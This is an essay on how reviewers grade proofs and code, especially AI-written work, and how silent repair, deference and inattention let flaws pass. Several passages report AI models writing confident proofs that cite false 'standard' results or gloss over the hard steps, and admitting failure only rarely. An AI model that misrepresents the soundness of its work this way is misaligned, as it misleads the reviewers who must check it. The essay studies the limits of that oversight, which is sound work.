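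These findings are compatible because experts can agree about a typical proof and still disagree about whether a particular step needs more support. Their judgment also depends on the proof's purpose. Weber and Czocher's participants were less tolerant of gaps in a proof meant to establish a new result than in one written for enjoyment in an expository journal.

Asking for a score leaves more room for disagreement. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, four professors marked seven student proofs on a ten-point scale, and their marks differed by at least three points on most of them. They had to judge how serious each error was and what the student had been thinking. Two reviewers can therefore notice the same flaw and give quite different scores, even if neither silently repairs it.

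### The same proof from a colleague and a student

In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) examined how much a reader's judgement of a proof depends on who they think wrote it. They reanalysed interviews with nine research mathematicians at one American university, all of whom had taught courses involving proofs.

The interviews used three statements suited to a first course on proof. One was about the last digits of certain numbers, another was that there are 100 consecutive whole numbers with no prime among them, and the third was about a relation between angles. Each statement had a complete proof and an incomplete one. The incomplete proofs had small omissions, such as what kind of number a variable stood for, and all nine mathematicians could follow them.

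The interviewer first presented the three incomplete proofs as proofs a colleague had given in a lecture. The mathematicians said whether each was correct and commented on it as teaching. The interviewer then presented the same proofs as student work and asked whether they were correct and how many marks out of ten they deserved. The mathematicians also marked the complete versions as student work, and finally answered general questions about proof in their courses.

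Most of the mathematicians accepted the proofs when they read them as a colleague's work, but were more critical of the same proofs when they read them as a student's. Davies and colleagues focus on the reasons the mathematicians gave and do not count how many verdicts changed.

One mathematician read a colleague's proofs assuming they would be "correct and good". An error in the colleague's lecture would be so surprising that the mathematician would wonder whether a student had copied it down wrongly. This deference could hide a real error, because the reader would blame it on someone else.

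Another mathematician described something closer to silent repair, saying that "we assume people mean what we think they mean" instead of what they write. This person added that students sometimes get away with gaps as a result, and that an introductory course should probably hold them more accountable. The remark shows that at least one experienced reader recognises the general habit, but not that anyone silently repaired these particular proofs.

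Whether a gap was acceptable also depended on the proof's purpose and the student's level, reasons that involved neither trust nor repair. Five mathematicians said that gaps were not much of a problem when a colleague presented a proof in a lecture, and one thought them useful because students would have to work out why the step holds. A student's proof, however, is meant to show that the student understands the argument. One mathematician would have accepted the incomplete proof about 100 consecutive numbers from a student in a more advanced course, but was less convinced by it from a beginner.

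The experiment can't separate these influences. It had only nine participants, and all of them judged the colleague's version first. They had therefore already read each proof when they marked the student's version, and might have become more critical whoever the author was. The task also changed from discussing a lecture to awarding marks. The effect of authorship would have been much clearer if half the participants had seen the student's version first and everyone had answered the same questions both times. Since the proofs were essentially sound, the results also don't show that trust in a colleague makes mathematicians overlook false steps.

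Weber's participants reported a similar difference when he asked about it directly. Six of the eight said they would check a student's proof differently from a mathematician's. Four said they would be more inclined to think a dubious step was wrong if a student had written it. One of them would assume that the steps in a mathematician's proof were probably right and work hard to justify each one.

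This suggests that readers can defer to an author and fill in gaps at the same time. Because the reader trusts the author, they look for a way to make a strange step work. If they find one, they may take it as further evidence that the author was right, even though they supplied the justification themselves.

### How often the charitable reading is right

Reading in the author's favour would be a bad habit if it usually led referees to accept false theorems. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger on Proofs and Prompts, gives some evidence about how often papers contain serious errors and how often the only problem is the wording.

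Gehrunger and colleagues studied papers on arXiv, a website where researchers can post work without having it refereed. They asked GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, to extract each paper's main theorems and search for explicit counterexamples. A counterexample is a case that satisfies a theorem's conditions but not its conclusion. For example, 0 is a counterexample to the claim that 1 is the only real solution of x² = x. A further stage verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

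| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August to September 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge: clear intent but a literal gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

In the earlier group, the search found a counterexample in almost two thirds of the papers. In about nine in ten of those papers, the problem was only an edge case or a minor error. So a reader who assumed the author meant something true, or nearly true, would usually have been right.

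Deciding what an author meant takes judgment. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes language models that refuted published conjectures with very simple examples, including the trivial group, which has only one element. The researchers thought the models had probably misread what the authors intended. An "edge" result may likewise reflect a theorem's wording more than its author's understanding.

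The search also could not detect a bad proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexample. The table therefore gives little idea of how many proofs contain gaps.

The share of papers with major errors fell from about 6% to 1.5%, but the later figure represents only two papers. Gehrunger thinks some authors probably ran an AI check and fixed what it found before posting. More of the recent papers may also be partly AI-written, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in AI-written arguments. If so, part of the fall would be due to errors becoming harder to find.

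Bernstein quotes an older count, based on a human reader's work, by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. Lamport looked at 51 reviews that George Bergman had written for *Mathematical Reviews*, which reviews published papers, and judged that Bergman had found an error in exactly a third of the papers. The sample depends on which papers one reviewer happened to receive, but it shows that a careful reader can still find many errors after publication.

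Many corrections never reach the published record. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen papers and finding five real mistakes. One was in a paper he co-wrote in 2023. His co-author had noticed it a few months earlier, and the theorem still seems to hold with a corrected argument. Both authors knew about the problem, so this was not silent repair, but someone reading only the published paper would not have known that the proof needed correcting. Some of the other mistakes made the stated theorem false.

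### The case for charity

*Transferable and Fixable Proofs* (D'Alessandro, 2023) argues that mathematicians are right to accept some proofs that need correction. A competing view is that a proof must be *transferable*, meaning that a typical expert can become convinced of the theorem using only the proof and what they already know. The reader may have to work hard and fill in straightforward omissions, but should not have to invent a way around a serious error.

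D'Alessandro points out that mathematicians accept proofs that fail this test. Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, contained incorrect statements and incomplete arguments. Other mathematicians spent years working through the papers and found they could fix these flaws with methods Perelman had introduced. They still credit Perelman with proving the conjecture.

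D'Alessandro proposes a less demanding standard, that an acceptable proof must be *corrigible*. Its outline must be correct, and the mathematical community must be able to fix its errors without developing significant new mathematics. A reader doesn't have to know how to make every repair, as long as they have good reason to think the community could. Under this standard, an acceptable proof can contain errors as well as acceptable omissions.

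De Toffoli (2021) suggests in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* that it may be too strict to require a correct proof for justified belief in a theorem, because careful, capable mathematicians sometimes make mistakes.

There is also a practical argument against requiring referees to check proofs more thoroughly. According to D'Alessandro, the median time from submission to acceptance at several leading journals was already more than a year and a half in 2020. If referees had to spend twice as long checking, mathematics would advance more slowly and fewer people might agree to referee. Mathematicians reread and improve the proofs of important results anyway, and errors in papers that nobody uses do little harm.

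In *Some Instructive Mathematical Errors*, Brent describes an error in a refereed journal that led at least one author who relied on the result to make further errors. Important errors can also go unnoticed for years. Still, these cases have to be weighed against the effort of checking every paper much more thoroughly.

*The Psychology of Peer Review* adds that harsh referees are not always more accurate. Finding a flaw can make a referee feel clever, and rejecting a paper can feel safer than risking an embarrassing approval. Once they have a counterexample, referees may stop asking what the author was trying to prove. The post therefore recommends checking how the author uses an idea elsewhere in the paper. If the proof excludes the problematic case, the author probably forgot to exclude it from the theorem.

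The natural response is then to repair the gap openly. This can especially help early-career mathematicians and others less familiar with the field's conventions.

Journals have strong reasons to be charitable toward imperfect papers. Most errors in the arXiv study were easy to repair, and rejecting all such papers would waste a lot of good mathematics.

### When the review is a test of the author

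Mathematicians still have good reason to read an AI system's proof charitably when they only want to know whether the theorem is true, but they have less reason to when the review is meant to measure how well the system can prove things.

D'Alessandro imagines Alice, a poorly prepared calculus student who half remembers a standard proof and writes down a few confused lines. Any calculus teacher could turn them into a proof without inventing new mathematics. D'Alessandro still considers her attempt unacceptable because it lacks a clear and workable plan. Yet a teacher who knows the standard proof could easily read such a plan into her lines. To apply D'Alessandro's standard fairly, the teacher would need to separate what Alice wrote from what they remembered of the proof.

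Referees give established mathematicians some leeway because their past work shows what they can do. A new AI system has no such record yet, and a reviewer whose scores will form that record can't use it to justify a lighter check. Referees also would not normally trust a human author in one area because of good work in another, so a system's success in one area doesn't justify a lighter check elsewhere.

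The wording of a proof may also be weaker evidence of understanding when an AI system wrote it than when a person did. One mathematician in Davies and colleagues' study did not mind a student jumping from "n² is even" to "n is even", because they thought nobody would write that argument without understanding it. That guess is reasonable but uncertain for a student, and riskier for a language model, which has seen many standard proofs and may be able to reproduce a familiar step without being able to justify it.

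Referees may also lose other clues. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees becomes suspicious when the writing suddenly gets careless or the level of detail changes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, observes that these models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental problem. A referee who checks suspicious-looking passages most closely could miss it.

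Later readers can catch some of these problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's release of hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers had led to three withdrawals and 14 repairs within days. They consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics. But these results were prominent and attracted immediate attention, while an ordinary proof that a reviewer scores for training may never get a second reader.

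Mathematicians already judge authors whose competence is in question when they mark students' work. Three of Davies and colleagues' participants said they would allow more gaps in an exam than in homework, because students in exams are short of time. In general, though, they wanted students to include enough of the argument to show they understood it.

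## Expert review of proofs written by AI

Mathematicians who grade AI-written proofs often have to read quickly, and the proofs come from an author with no reputation to protect. Two projects, one using competition problems and the other research problems, have published enough detail to show how the grading works.

### Grading competition proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* covers 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 problems, most of them from competitions for school students. Thirteen judges graded the proofs in four weeks, giving an average of more than 400 verdicts each. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of national selection for it.

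Judges saw the problem, the proof without the model's name and, where one existed, an official solution. They marked the proof correct or incorrect, wrote a short justification and could comment on individual sentences. They could also abstain, or flag a verdict as uncertain, which happened with fewer than 3% of the proofs. To prevent overly strict grading, the organisers told judges what sort of omissions and how many mistakes a correct proof could contain. The judges marked 43% of the proofs correct. The models' output rarely helped them find the incorrect ones, because in more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, the models stated only 114 times that they could not solve the problem.

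A second judge graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed with the first on 90.4% of them. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p². Setting this equal to 0.904 gives an error rate of about 5% for each judge.

The assumption that judges' errors are independent is doubtful if judges silently repair what they read, because people with the same training may well fill the same gap and so agree. Whether or not errors are independent, the average judge's error rate equals half the 9.6% disagreement rate, or 4.8%, plus the share of proofs that both judges got wrong. If errors are independent, that share is about 0.25%. If it were 5%, the average error rate would be nearly 10%, and the judges would still agree 90.4% of the time.

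The 5% figure also averages over sound and flawed proofs. When the coordinator looked into disagreements, most came from an error that one judge had overlooked. If the double-graded proofs were flawed as often as the rest, judges disagreed on up to one in six of the flawed ones. Each judge would then have passed up to one in twelve of the flawed proofs while the other judge caught the error, plus any that both passed. The judges may have missed these errors or repaired them without noticing, and the grades don't show which. Deference to the author seems less likely, because judges did not know which model had written a proof.

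After several hundred proofs, the organisers began showing judges a summary by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, which listed possible gaps and missing steps but gave no verdict. Judges reported working faster and finding errors more accurately. To check that judges had not started following the model, the organisers compared how often human verdicts matched o4-mini's before and after the change. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries introduced no bias.

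That check didn't measure whether judges caught more errors, so the claim of improvement relies on their own impression. A list of issues could also lead judges to catch more of the gaps on it and fewer of the others, which could leave the overall rate of agreement unchanged.

### Grading research proofs

Solutions to research problems need specialist reviewers. For the second batch of First Proof, Abouzaid and colleagues brought referees to Harvard for two days in June 2026 to grade 39 solutions by four AI systems. Two or three referees read each solution. Each had an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, to hide which system had written it. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) notes that review of a typical proof takes half a year or more. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading AI solutions is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

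The editors rated five solutions essentially flawless and asked for minor revisions to twelve. They asked for major revisions to three and rejected nineteen.

Referees repeatedly complained that the solutions explained routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones. Some solutions appealed to "standard arguments" at the crucial point, or cited papers that did not contain the result. Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, suggests that this happens because the models' training data contains many examples of the routine steps and none of the new ones. Referees used to human papers expect a missing step to be easy, which could badly mislead them when they review AI proofs.

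One rejected solution shows how little a flawed proof can differ on the page from a correct one. The proof, about an equation with random noise, needed a property to hold everywhere, but the theorem it cited guarantees the property only almost everywhere, meaning outside a negligible set. Someone who knew the theorem could easily have read the right wording into the citation and missed the error. All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors remarked that a non-expert would have struggled to isolate the error.

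Referees also recorded some of what they had to supply. They rated one solution essentially flawless, but a referee noted that it never stated which of several methods it used for a standard calculation, apart from one passing use of the word "cellular". This made the solution hard to verify. The referee repaired the gap openly by working out the method and saying so.

*RMA* (2026), which describes another system for research mathematics, reports that at least three experts assessed each solution to a First Proof problem. The researchers counted a problem as solved only if every expert judged the solution correct, and as inconclusive if the experts split. Requiring unanimity keeps one lenient expert from getting a flawed proof accepted, but a proof with a gap can still pass if every expert fills the gap in the same way.

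### Approvals that did not last

The first batch of First Proof was less formal. In February, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten research questions whose answers were not yet published and invited anyone to try them with AI. Companies largely judged their own attempts, with help from outside experts.

According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company first believed that its attempt at Problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and further community analysis. The Sociable quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as counting at least six likely successes, including Problem 2, "based on feedback from experts". OpenAI's account implies that the company initially counted Problem 2 and later removed it, although The Sociable presents six as a later, higher count.

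#### The flaw in Problem 2

Problem 2 is to determine whether one function can make a certain integral nonzero across a whole family of cases. Paul Nelson, who set the problem, wrote the official commentary on an attempt by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, a public model that the organisers had tested themselves. The model started well by reducing the problem, as Nelson's own solution does, to finding a second function, V, for which a simpler integral is not zero. It then tried to choose V so that the quantity inside the integral was constant wherever it was nonzero, which would ensure that the integral wasn't zero. It cited a "standard Howe-vector existence result" for this, but Nelson explains that no V has the claimed property.

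OpenAI's submission, *First Proof?* (2026), came from a different, internal model, and OpenAI does not identify the flaw or the person who found it. But the submission contains a very similar step. Proposition 2.3 states that there is a V that equals 1 on a small set of matrices and 0 on the rest of the region being considered. The text beneath it calls this "the familiar construction of the normalised Howe vector".

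Nelson's objection also applies to this proposition. Multiplying every entry of a matrix by the same suitable number can change V only by a nonzero factor. But the same multiplication can move a matrix from inside the small set, where V is supposed to be 1, to outside it, where V is supposed to be 0. This is impossible, because multiplying 1 by a nonzero number cannot give 0.

The fatal flaw was therefore probably a false statement presented as a known result. Nelson's commentary exposed that kind of error, although it was about another model's proof, and OpenAI also credits analysis by unnamed readers.

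It is less clear why the early readers missed the error. Howe vectors exist, so a specialist might have remembered a true result about them and accepted the proposition as close enough, much as people accept Moses in the question about the ark. Others may have deferred to the references the model supplied, or skipped the proposition. A full silent repair seems less likely, because Nelson's argument rules out the whole strategy and no correct version of the step would have completed the proof.

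The experts had also influenced some of the proofs they judged. For some problems, OpenAI asked its model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts commented, so any later approval partly reflects the reviewers' comments. OpenAI also sometimes chose the best of several attempts. It disclosed these practices and acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation.

#### Second thoughts at Google

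*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google team's tests of two versions of Aletheia, an AI system for mathematical research. Problem 8 is whether certain surfaces made of flat pieces can always be smoothed in a particular way. Before the deadline, all three experts passed version A's solution after what the paper calls quick appraisals. On a closer reading, one expert found "some gaps, arguably errors", and another thought it "a bit short of correct". The team changed its verdict to inadequate.

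Three outside specialists also passed version B's solution, but a mathematician at Google had reservations, so the team asked for more opinions. Five of seven experts eventually accepted it. Feng and colleagues concluded that all seven essentially agreed about the mathematics. None reported an error, but most found parts of two steps vague. The experts disagreed about whether a journal would call the necessary changes minor.

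One expert thought both solutions needed more detail at the same place, where smoothings near the corners must join smoothings along the edges. Mohammed Abouzaid, who set the problem, had found the same weakness in public models' attempts. He explains in the official First Proof commentary that those attempts never discussed whether the choices made at different corners and edges were compatible, so there had to be a gap somewhere. Finding the error in one of them still took a careful reading. Abouzaid's own proof avoids most of this work, but the models' errors could be fixed only with long calculations.

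Abouzaid knew where the difficulty was and looked for it. The three experts who passed version A's solution may have assumed, correctly, that the pieces could be joined, and credited the proof with showing it. That would roughly be silent repair. But in a quick appraisal, they could just as plausibly have missed the gap.

Version A's solution to Problem 7 had a flaw similar to "divide by x". It used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape, without showing that the rule applied. The rule holds for finite shapes but can fail for infinite ones. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls the error "highly concealed". Google's final assessment identifies it, but the official commentary had already warned about this fallacy, so we can't tell whether the experts would have noticed it unaided.

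Early verdicts could also be too harsh. Google's team guessed that version B's solution to Problem 7 was wrong, partly because earlier solutions of similar complexity had been, but later found it correct. They also recorded a correct solution to Problem 10 as incorrect after an expert and the lead author misunderstood each other.

Later checking supports some quick approvals. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes one of the systems in the second batch, mentions a separate problem that one of its researchers had posed. Three outside experts judged the AI system's argument likely correct, and they and the researcher later verified most of it.

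### A false statement in familiar material

In the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes missing an error. He is formalising a proof of Fermat's last theorem in Lean and needed the theory of algebraic objects called finite flat group schemes. He gave classic papers on the subject to Claude Fable and ChatGPT and had them write an exposition together. He read it through, then passed it to the Logos team, whose AI tool would translate it into Lean.

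The next day, Logos reported that its tool had found an explicit counterexample to one claim. Buzzard looked again and saw that the exposition's description of a standard construction was "simply wrong". He wrote that he had missed the error, and he corrected the document.

Buzzard recognised the error once he saw the counterexample, so he probably didn't miss it for lack of knowledge. He may have known the construction so well that he read the correct description in place of the false one, or he may have skimmed a passage that looked routine. His account doesn't make clear which. It seems less likely that he deferred to the models, since he took up Lean because he no longer trusted many human mathematicians on technical details, but he may have expected a summary of classic papers to be reliable.

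He was impressed that the objection was a counterexample, which leaves no explanation for a reader to fill in. A reader who says instead that an argument is hard to follow invites the author to explain it again, and an expert reader may then supply the explanation without being asked.

When a colleague later sent Buzzard a twelve-page AI-written counterexample to a question of Grothendieck's, he declined to read it and asked for a Lean version. It arrived after four hours, and he needed less than five minutes to check that it stated the right theorem and compiled. Because he never read the original argument, he could not have repaired a flaw in it without noticing.

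But most people can't check every result themselves, so they rely on people who have. Earlier in the same Xena post, Buzzard recalls that when OpenAI announced an AI disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, mathematicians with early access vouched for the argument. He knew many of them and trusted "a few". If those mathematicians had repaired the argument without noticing, people who accepted the result on their word couldn't have seen the repair.

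### Eighteen assessments of ten results

In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of individual chapters in OpenAI's August 2026 write-up of its ten results. They had taken part in the review project that produced the assessments. They found no confirmed substantive error remaining in any principal result.

The depth of the checking varied. Reviewers of Chapter 1 recalculated a central constant and got the same value, about 0.604, but did not recheck all the estimates. Three chapters had only one assessment each. In Chapter 10, the manuscript called a calculation "direct" without showing it. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as an omission unless someone finds that the calculation fails.

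Neither of the two assessments of Chapter 8 confirmed an error, but one recommended minor revisions and the other recommended major ones because several steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as incompletely verified rather than choosing a verdict between the two. The more lenient reviewer may have been able to fill in those steps, or may not have tried. If that reviewer had listed the steps they worked out themselves, other readers would know which.

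Later research supports some of the conclusions but does not verify their original proofs. One mathematician has proved a stronger version of the main result in Chapter 7. If the definitions match, the original theorem follows from this stronger version, even if the original proof contains a gap.

#### The missing overbar

An early audit of Chapter 6 reported that a lemma had a condition the wrong way round. The lemma concerned the probability of failure, written as a W with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the formula referred to the probability of success instead. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula and might have led to a counterexample to it. The reviewers withdrew the objection after they looked at the typeset page.

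Here too, reviewers judged a version that the author had not written, but this version was worse than the original. Software had changed the formula before anyone read it, so the change wasn't a mental slip. A more charitable reader who knew how the argument had to go might have read "success" as "failure" without noticing and reached the right verdict.

Reviewers can also be too harsh because they have a different proof in mind. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes an AI judge that flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs of propositions from Euclid. Two experts confirmed 26 of them. The other three proofs were sound. The judge had compared them with a fuller proof in Thomas Heath's edition and objected that they left out the case of cubes, which the propositions as stated did not include.

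A reviewer's mistaken objection is much easier to correct than a silent repair, because it points to a particular step that the author or another reviewer can recheck. If a reviewer repairs a flawed step without noticing and approves it, nobody has a reason to check it again.

### If most of the proofs are right

If nearly every AI proof is sound, a reviewer who fills in a missing step will nearly always fill in something true, and generous reading will seldom matter. Recent results might persuade some people that this is already the case. Scientific American reported that in the organisers' own tests for the first batch of First Proof, public models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems but got only two right. Four months later, at least one system had an acceptable solution to seven of the ten problems in the second batch. Boldt recounts that by August, AI systems had disproved the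 unit distance and Jacobian conjectures and proved the cycle double cover conjecture.

That may satisfy readers who only want to know which theorems to believe, but it is less convincing for people who collect grades, because they often choose problems that models still fail. *The Open Proof Corpus* aimed for problems that models would solve about half the time and added harder ones when the models did too well. In the second batch of First Proof, 22 of the 39 solutions did not pass. Newer systems would probably do better on those problems, but harder problems would again produce flawed proofs for reviewers to catch. Boldt, who lists the successes, also warns that AI proofs commonly contain subtle mistakes, some of them fatal.

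Reviewers are also harder to judge when most of the proofs are correct. Suppose that one proof in twenty is flawed. A reviewer who approved everything unread would have about a 60% chance of getting through ten proofs without approving a flawed one. A reviewer who caught half of the flaws would have about a 78% chance, and one who caught nine in ten would have about a 95% chance. Ten good results are therefore weak evidence of how many flaws a reviewer catches. OpenAI also selected its ten results for announcement, so they are a poor guide to the proofs its model writes in general.

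Reviewers may have a spotless record only because nobody looked for mistakes in the papers they approved. In November 2026, a month after OpenAI released another large batch of mathematics, Karagila reported in *Blog posts from 2026* (2026) that most of the people he had talked to were in no particular rush to read the papers. Some were debating whether anyone needed to decipher them at all.

Experts at OpenAI and Google withdrew approvals they had given, which shows that experts can pass a flawed proof. These cases don't show how often that happens, because nobody knows how many other flawed proofs the same experts caught or still believe are correct. Double grading gives a better idea of the rate, since it reveals flaws that one judge caught and another passed. Counting the flaws that every reviewer passes requires a study with deliberately planted errors.

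## Code review when the code is written by AI

For years, software researchers have planted bugs in code and counted how many of the bugs reviewers find. People wrote most of that code, but in some recent experiments researchers use AI-written material or tell reviewers that an AI system wrote what they are reading.

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before the team merges it into the main version. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the formal inspection meetings of the 1970s, which, according to some early reports, found up to 80% of errors before testing. Reviewers now mostly work alone and at different times. Their main difficulty is understanding why the author made a change and how it affects the rest of the program.

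### What the reviewer sees

A pull request shows a description of the change, the names the author chose, the lines added and removed, and usually the results of automated tests. All of these are clues to what the author intended, and a reviewer can easily assume that the code does what was intended. A description such as "fix crash on empty orders" gives the reviewer a goal before they have read any code, and a function name does the same for a smaller piece of the change. Because the screen shows mainly the changed lines, the reviewer may assume that the rest of the program passes them sensible inputs. If the tests pass, the reviewer may also assume that somebody has thought about the difficult cases.

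Suppose a website shows 20 items to a page, and an AI system submits this function to work out how many pages it needs:

```python
def page_count(total, size):
    return total // size
```

In Python, `//` divides and rounds down.

| Items | Pages returned | Pages needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 101 | 5 | 6 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

With 101 items, the last one never appears. But a reviewer who reads the name `page_count` knows that a partly filled page is still a page, so they may assume the division rounds up and approve the code. The only test uses 100 items, so it passes. This reviewer has made a silent repair, because the version they had in mind was something like `(total + size - 1) // size`, which gives 5 pages for 100 items and 6 for 101.

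Another reviewer might see a division and never think about rounding, which would be a miss. A third might approve the function because a respected colleague submitted it, which would be deference. The pull request would show the same approval in all three cases.

Reviewers can't just ignore the name and read the code literally, because this same line would be correct in a program that prints only full pages. They have to learn the intention from somewhere else and keep it separate from what the code does.

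### How many planted bugs reviewers find

Reviewers miss a lot of planted bugs, partly because they are looking for something else. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a code change with two security flaws. The first was an error message that included sensitive information, and the second was the use of MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly, to protect passwords. Of 33 reviewers with no special instructions, one found the first flaw and seven found the second. Of 41 reviewers told to look for security problems, 19 found the first and 25 found the second. Adding a security checklist to that instruction made no significant difference, even when the checklist was tailored to the change.

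Many of the uninstructed reviewers could probably have found the flaws if they had been looking for them. When asked afterwards why they had missed them, most gave ordinary reasons: they were concentrating on other things, had overlooked the code or did not know enough about security. A few gave reasons closer to silent repair. One had expected the password method to be configurable elsewhere in the software, and another had assumed that someone would do a separate security assessment. They seem to have imagined a safeguard outside the change and judged the code as if that safeguard existed.

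*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) describes similar assumptions in an experiment with 85 developers. One planted bug would crash the program if a function received "null", which in Java marks a missing value. Only 2 of 17 reviewers found it unaided. When an earlier reviewer's comment pointed out a similar bug elsewhere in the change, 13 of 21 found it. Some of those who missed it said they generally assume that a function won't receive a bad input. Similarly, a reviewer might read "divide by x" and assume that x is not 0.

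A comment about a similar bug did not clearly help reviewers find a *corner-case bug*, which appears only at the edge of the range of inputs, as in `page_count`. Ten of the 22 reviewers given such a comment found the bug, compared with 8 of the 25 who were not, a difference that could easily be chance. Some reviewers who missed corner-case bugs had assumed that the tests covered them. Others said that attending to the tests had drawn them away from the case that mattered. Reviewers who assume the tests include a check that isn't there have mentally supplied something the work needs, although they may also have used the tests as a reason not to look.

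The order of files in a change can also affect whether reviewers find a bug. *First Come First Served* (2022) reports an experiment with 106 participants in which 34 of 56 reviewers found a corner-case bug when its file came first, and 18 of 50 found it when its file came last. For a second bug, the difference was not significant (26 of 50 and 24 of 56). On average, reviewers had the first file on screen for about eight and a half minutes and the last for about six. Lost attention explains this pattern better than unnoticed repair, because a file's position should not make it easier for reviewers to mentally supply the correct code.

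Nearly three quarters of participants said the position of the bugs had not affected them. Reviewers evidently don't always know why they missed something, so the explanations they gave Braz and Spadini are weak evidence at best. Someone who has just learned about a bug may invent an assumption that would excuse missing it.

Changing the order in which reviewers read files is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a study of real pull requests, found only a modest link between a file's later position and hidden bugs, and it found hidden bugs in every position. Spadini and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which developers who read the tests before the program found more bugs in the tests but no more in the program.

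### Judging checks written by AI

An *assertion* is a line of code that stops a program if a stated condition is false. AI systems can write assertions to check other code, which might let people review a short condition instead of a long program. But this only helps if people can tell a good assertion from a bad one.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Participants saw a function and its description, which they could assume were correct, and judged whether an assertion about the function's result was correct. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions.

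The largest gap concerned a function that returns the items two lists have in common, listing each item once. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1], but the incorrect assertion required [1, 1]. The assertion included a condition that a count must equal 1, which removed no repeats because it counted items in the function's result, where each item appears only once anyway. However, the condition looks as if it removes repeats. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion called it incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

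This could well be silent repair. A reader who knows that the result should have no repeats takes "count equals 1" to mean "no repeats". But a reader who gave up on a dense line and guessed would have accepted it too. Kaufman and Murali's own explanations are that people may be inclined to accept AI suggestions, and that finding a logical error may take more mental effort than confirming that a statement is right.

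They also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. In 31 of the 50 cases, the programmer read the English description first and then used the code to confirm their expectations. That order makes it easier to repair the code mentally without noticing, because the reader already has a correct version in mind. When programmers decided that an assertion was wrong, they usually worked through an input that would make it fail, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. Someone who had repaired the line in their head would not have that suspicion, and so would have less reason to try such an input.

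Explanations in English did not help overall, even when they were correct. Participants were less accurate when an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions than when it was complete. Yet these incomplete explanations made them more confident than no explanation did, with average ratings of 4.25 and 3.99. AI-written pull requests often come with fluent descriptions, and this result gives little reason to think those descriptions will help reviewers find bugs.

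The experiment is a limited guide to current practice because both models are old and the researchers made half of the assertions wrong, a much higher rate than a reviewer would expect from a good system today. Results also varied widely around the average. Participants did not read generously on one function about matching brackets, where 82% spotted the incorrect assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one.

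### Changing the name on the code

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) tested whether reviewers miss more bugs when they believe AI wrote the code, as they should if they miss bugs because they defer to AI. Each of the 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed revision, which was either correct or incorrect and was labeled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. This suggests that reviewers don't defer to AI in particular. It doesn't establish that they repair flawed code without noticing, because complexity could also lead them to skim or to trust the suggestion whoever made it.

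A human author's rank seems to affect how reviewers rate code. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers varied whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer and whether the author had used AI. When the author was senior, reviewers rated the code 0.15 higher and the author 0.18 higher on standardised scales, but disclosing AI use had no detectable effect.

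Reviewers rated identical code higher when it was attributed to a senior engineer, which is evidence of deference. But seniority did not change how many comments they left, and Butler and colleagues did not measure how many bugs they found, so we can't tell whether the senior title led reviewers to miss any. Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, so people less used to it might react differently to the AI label.

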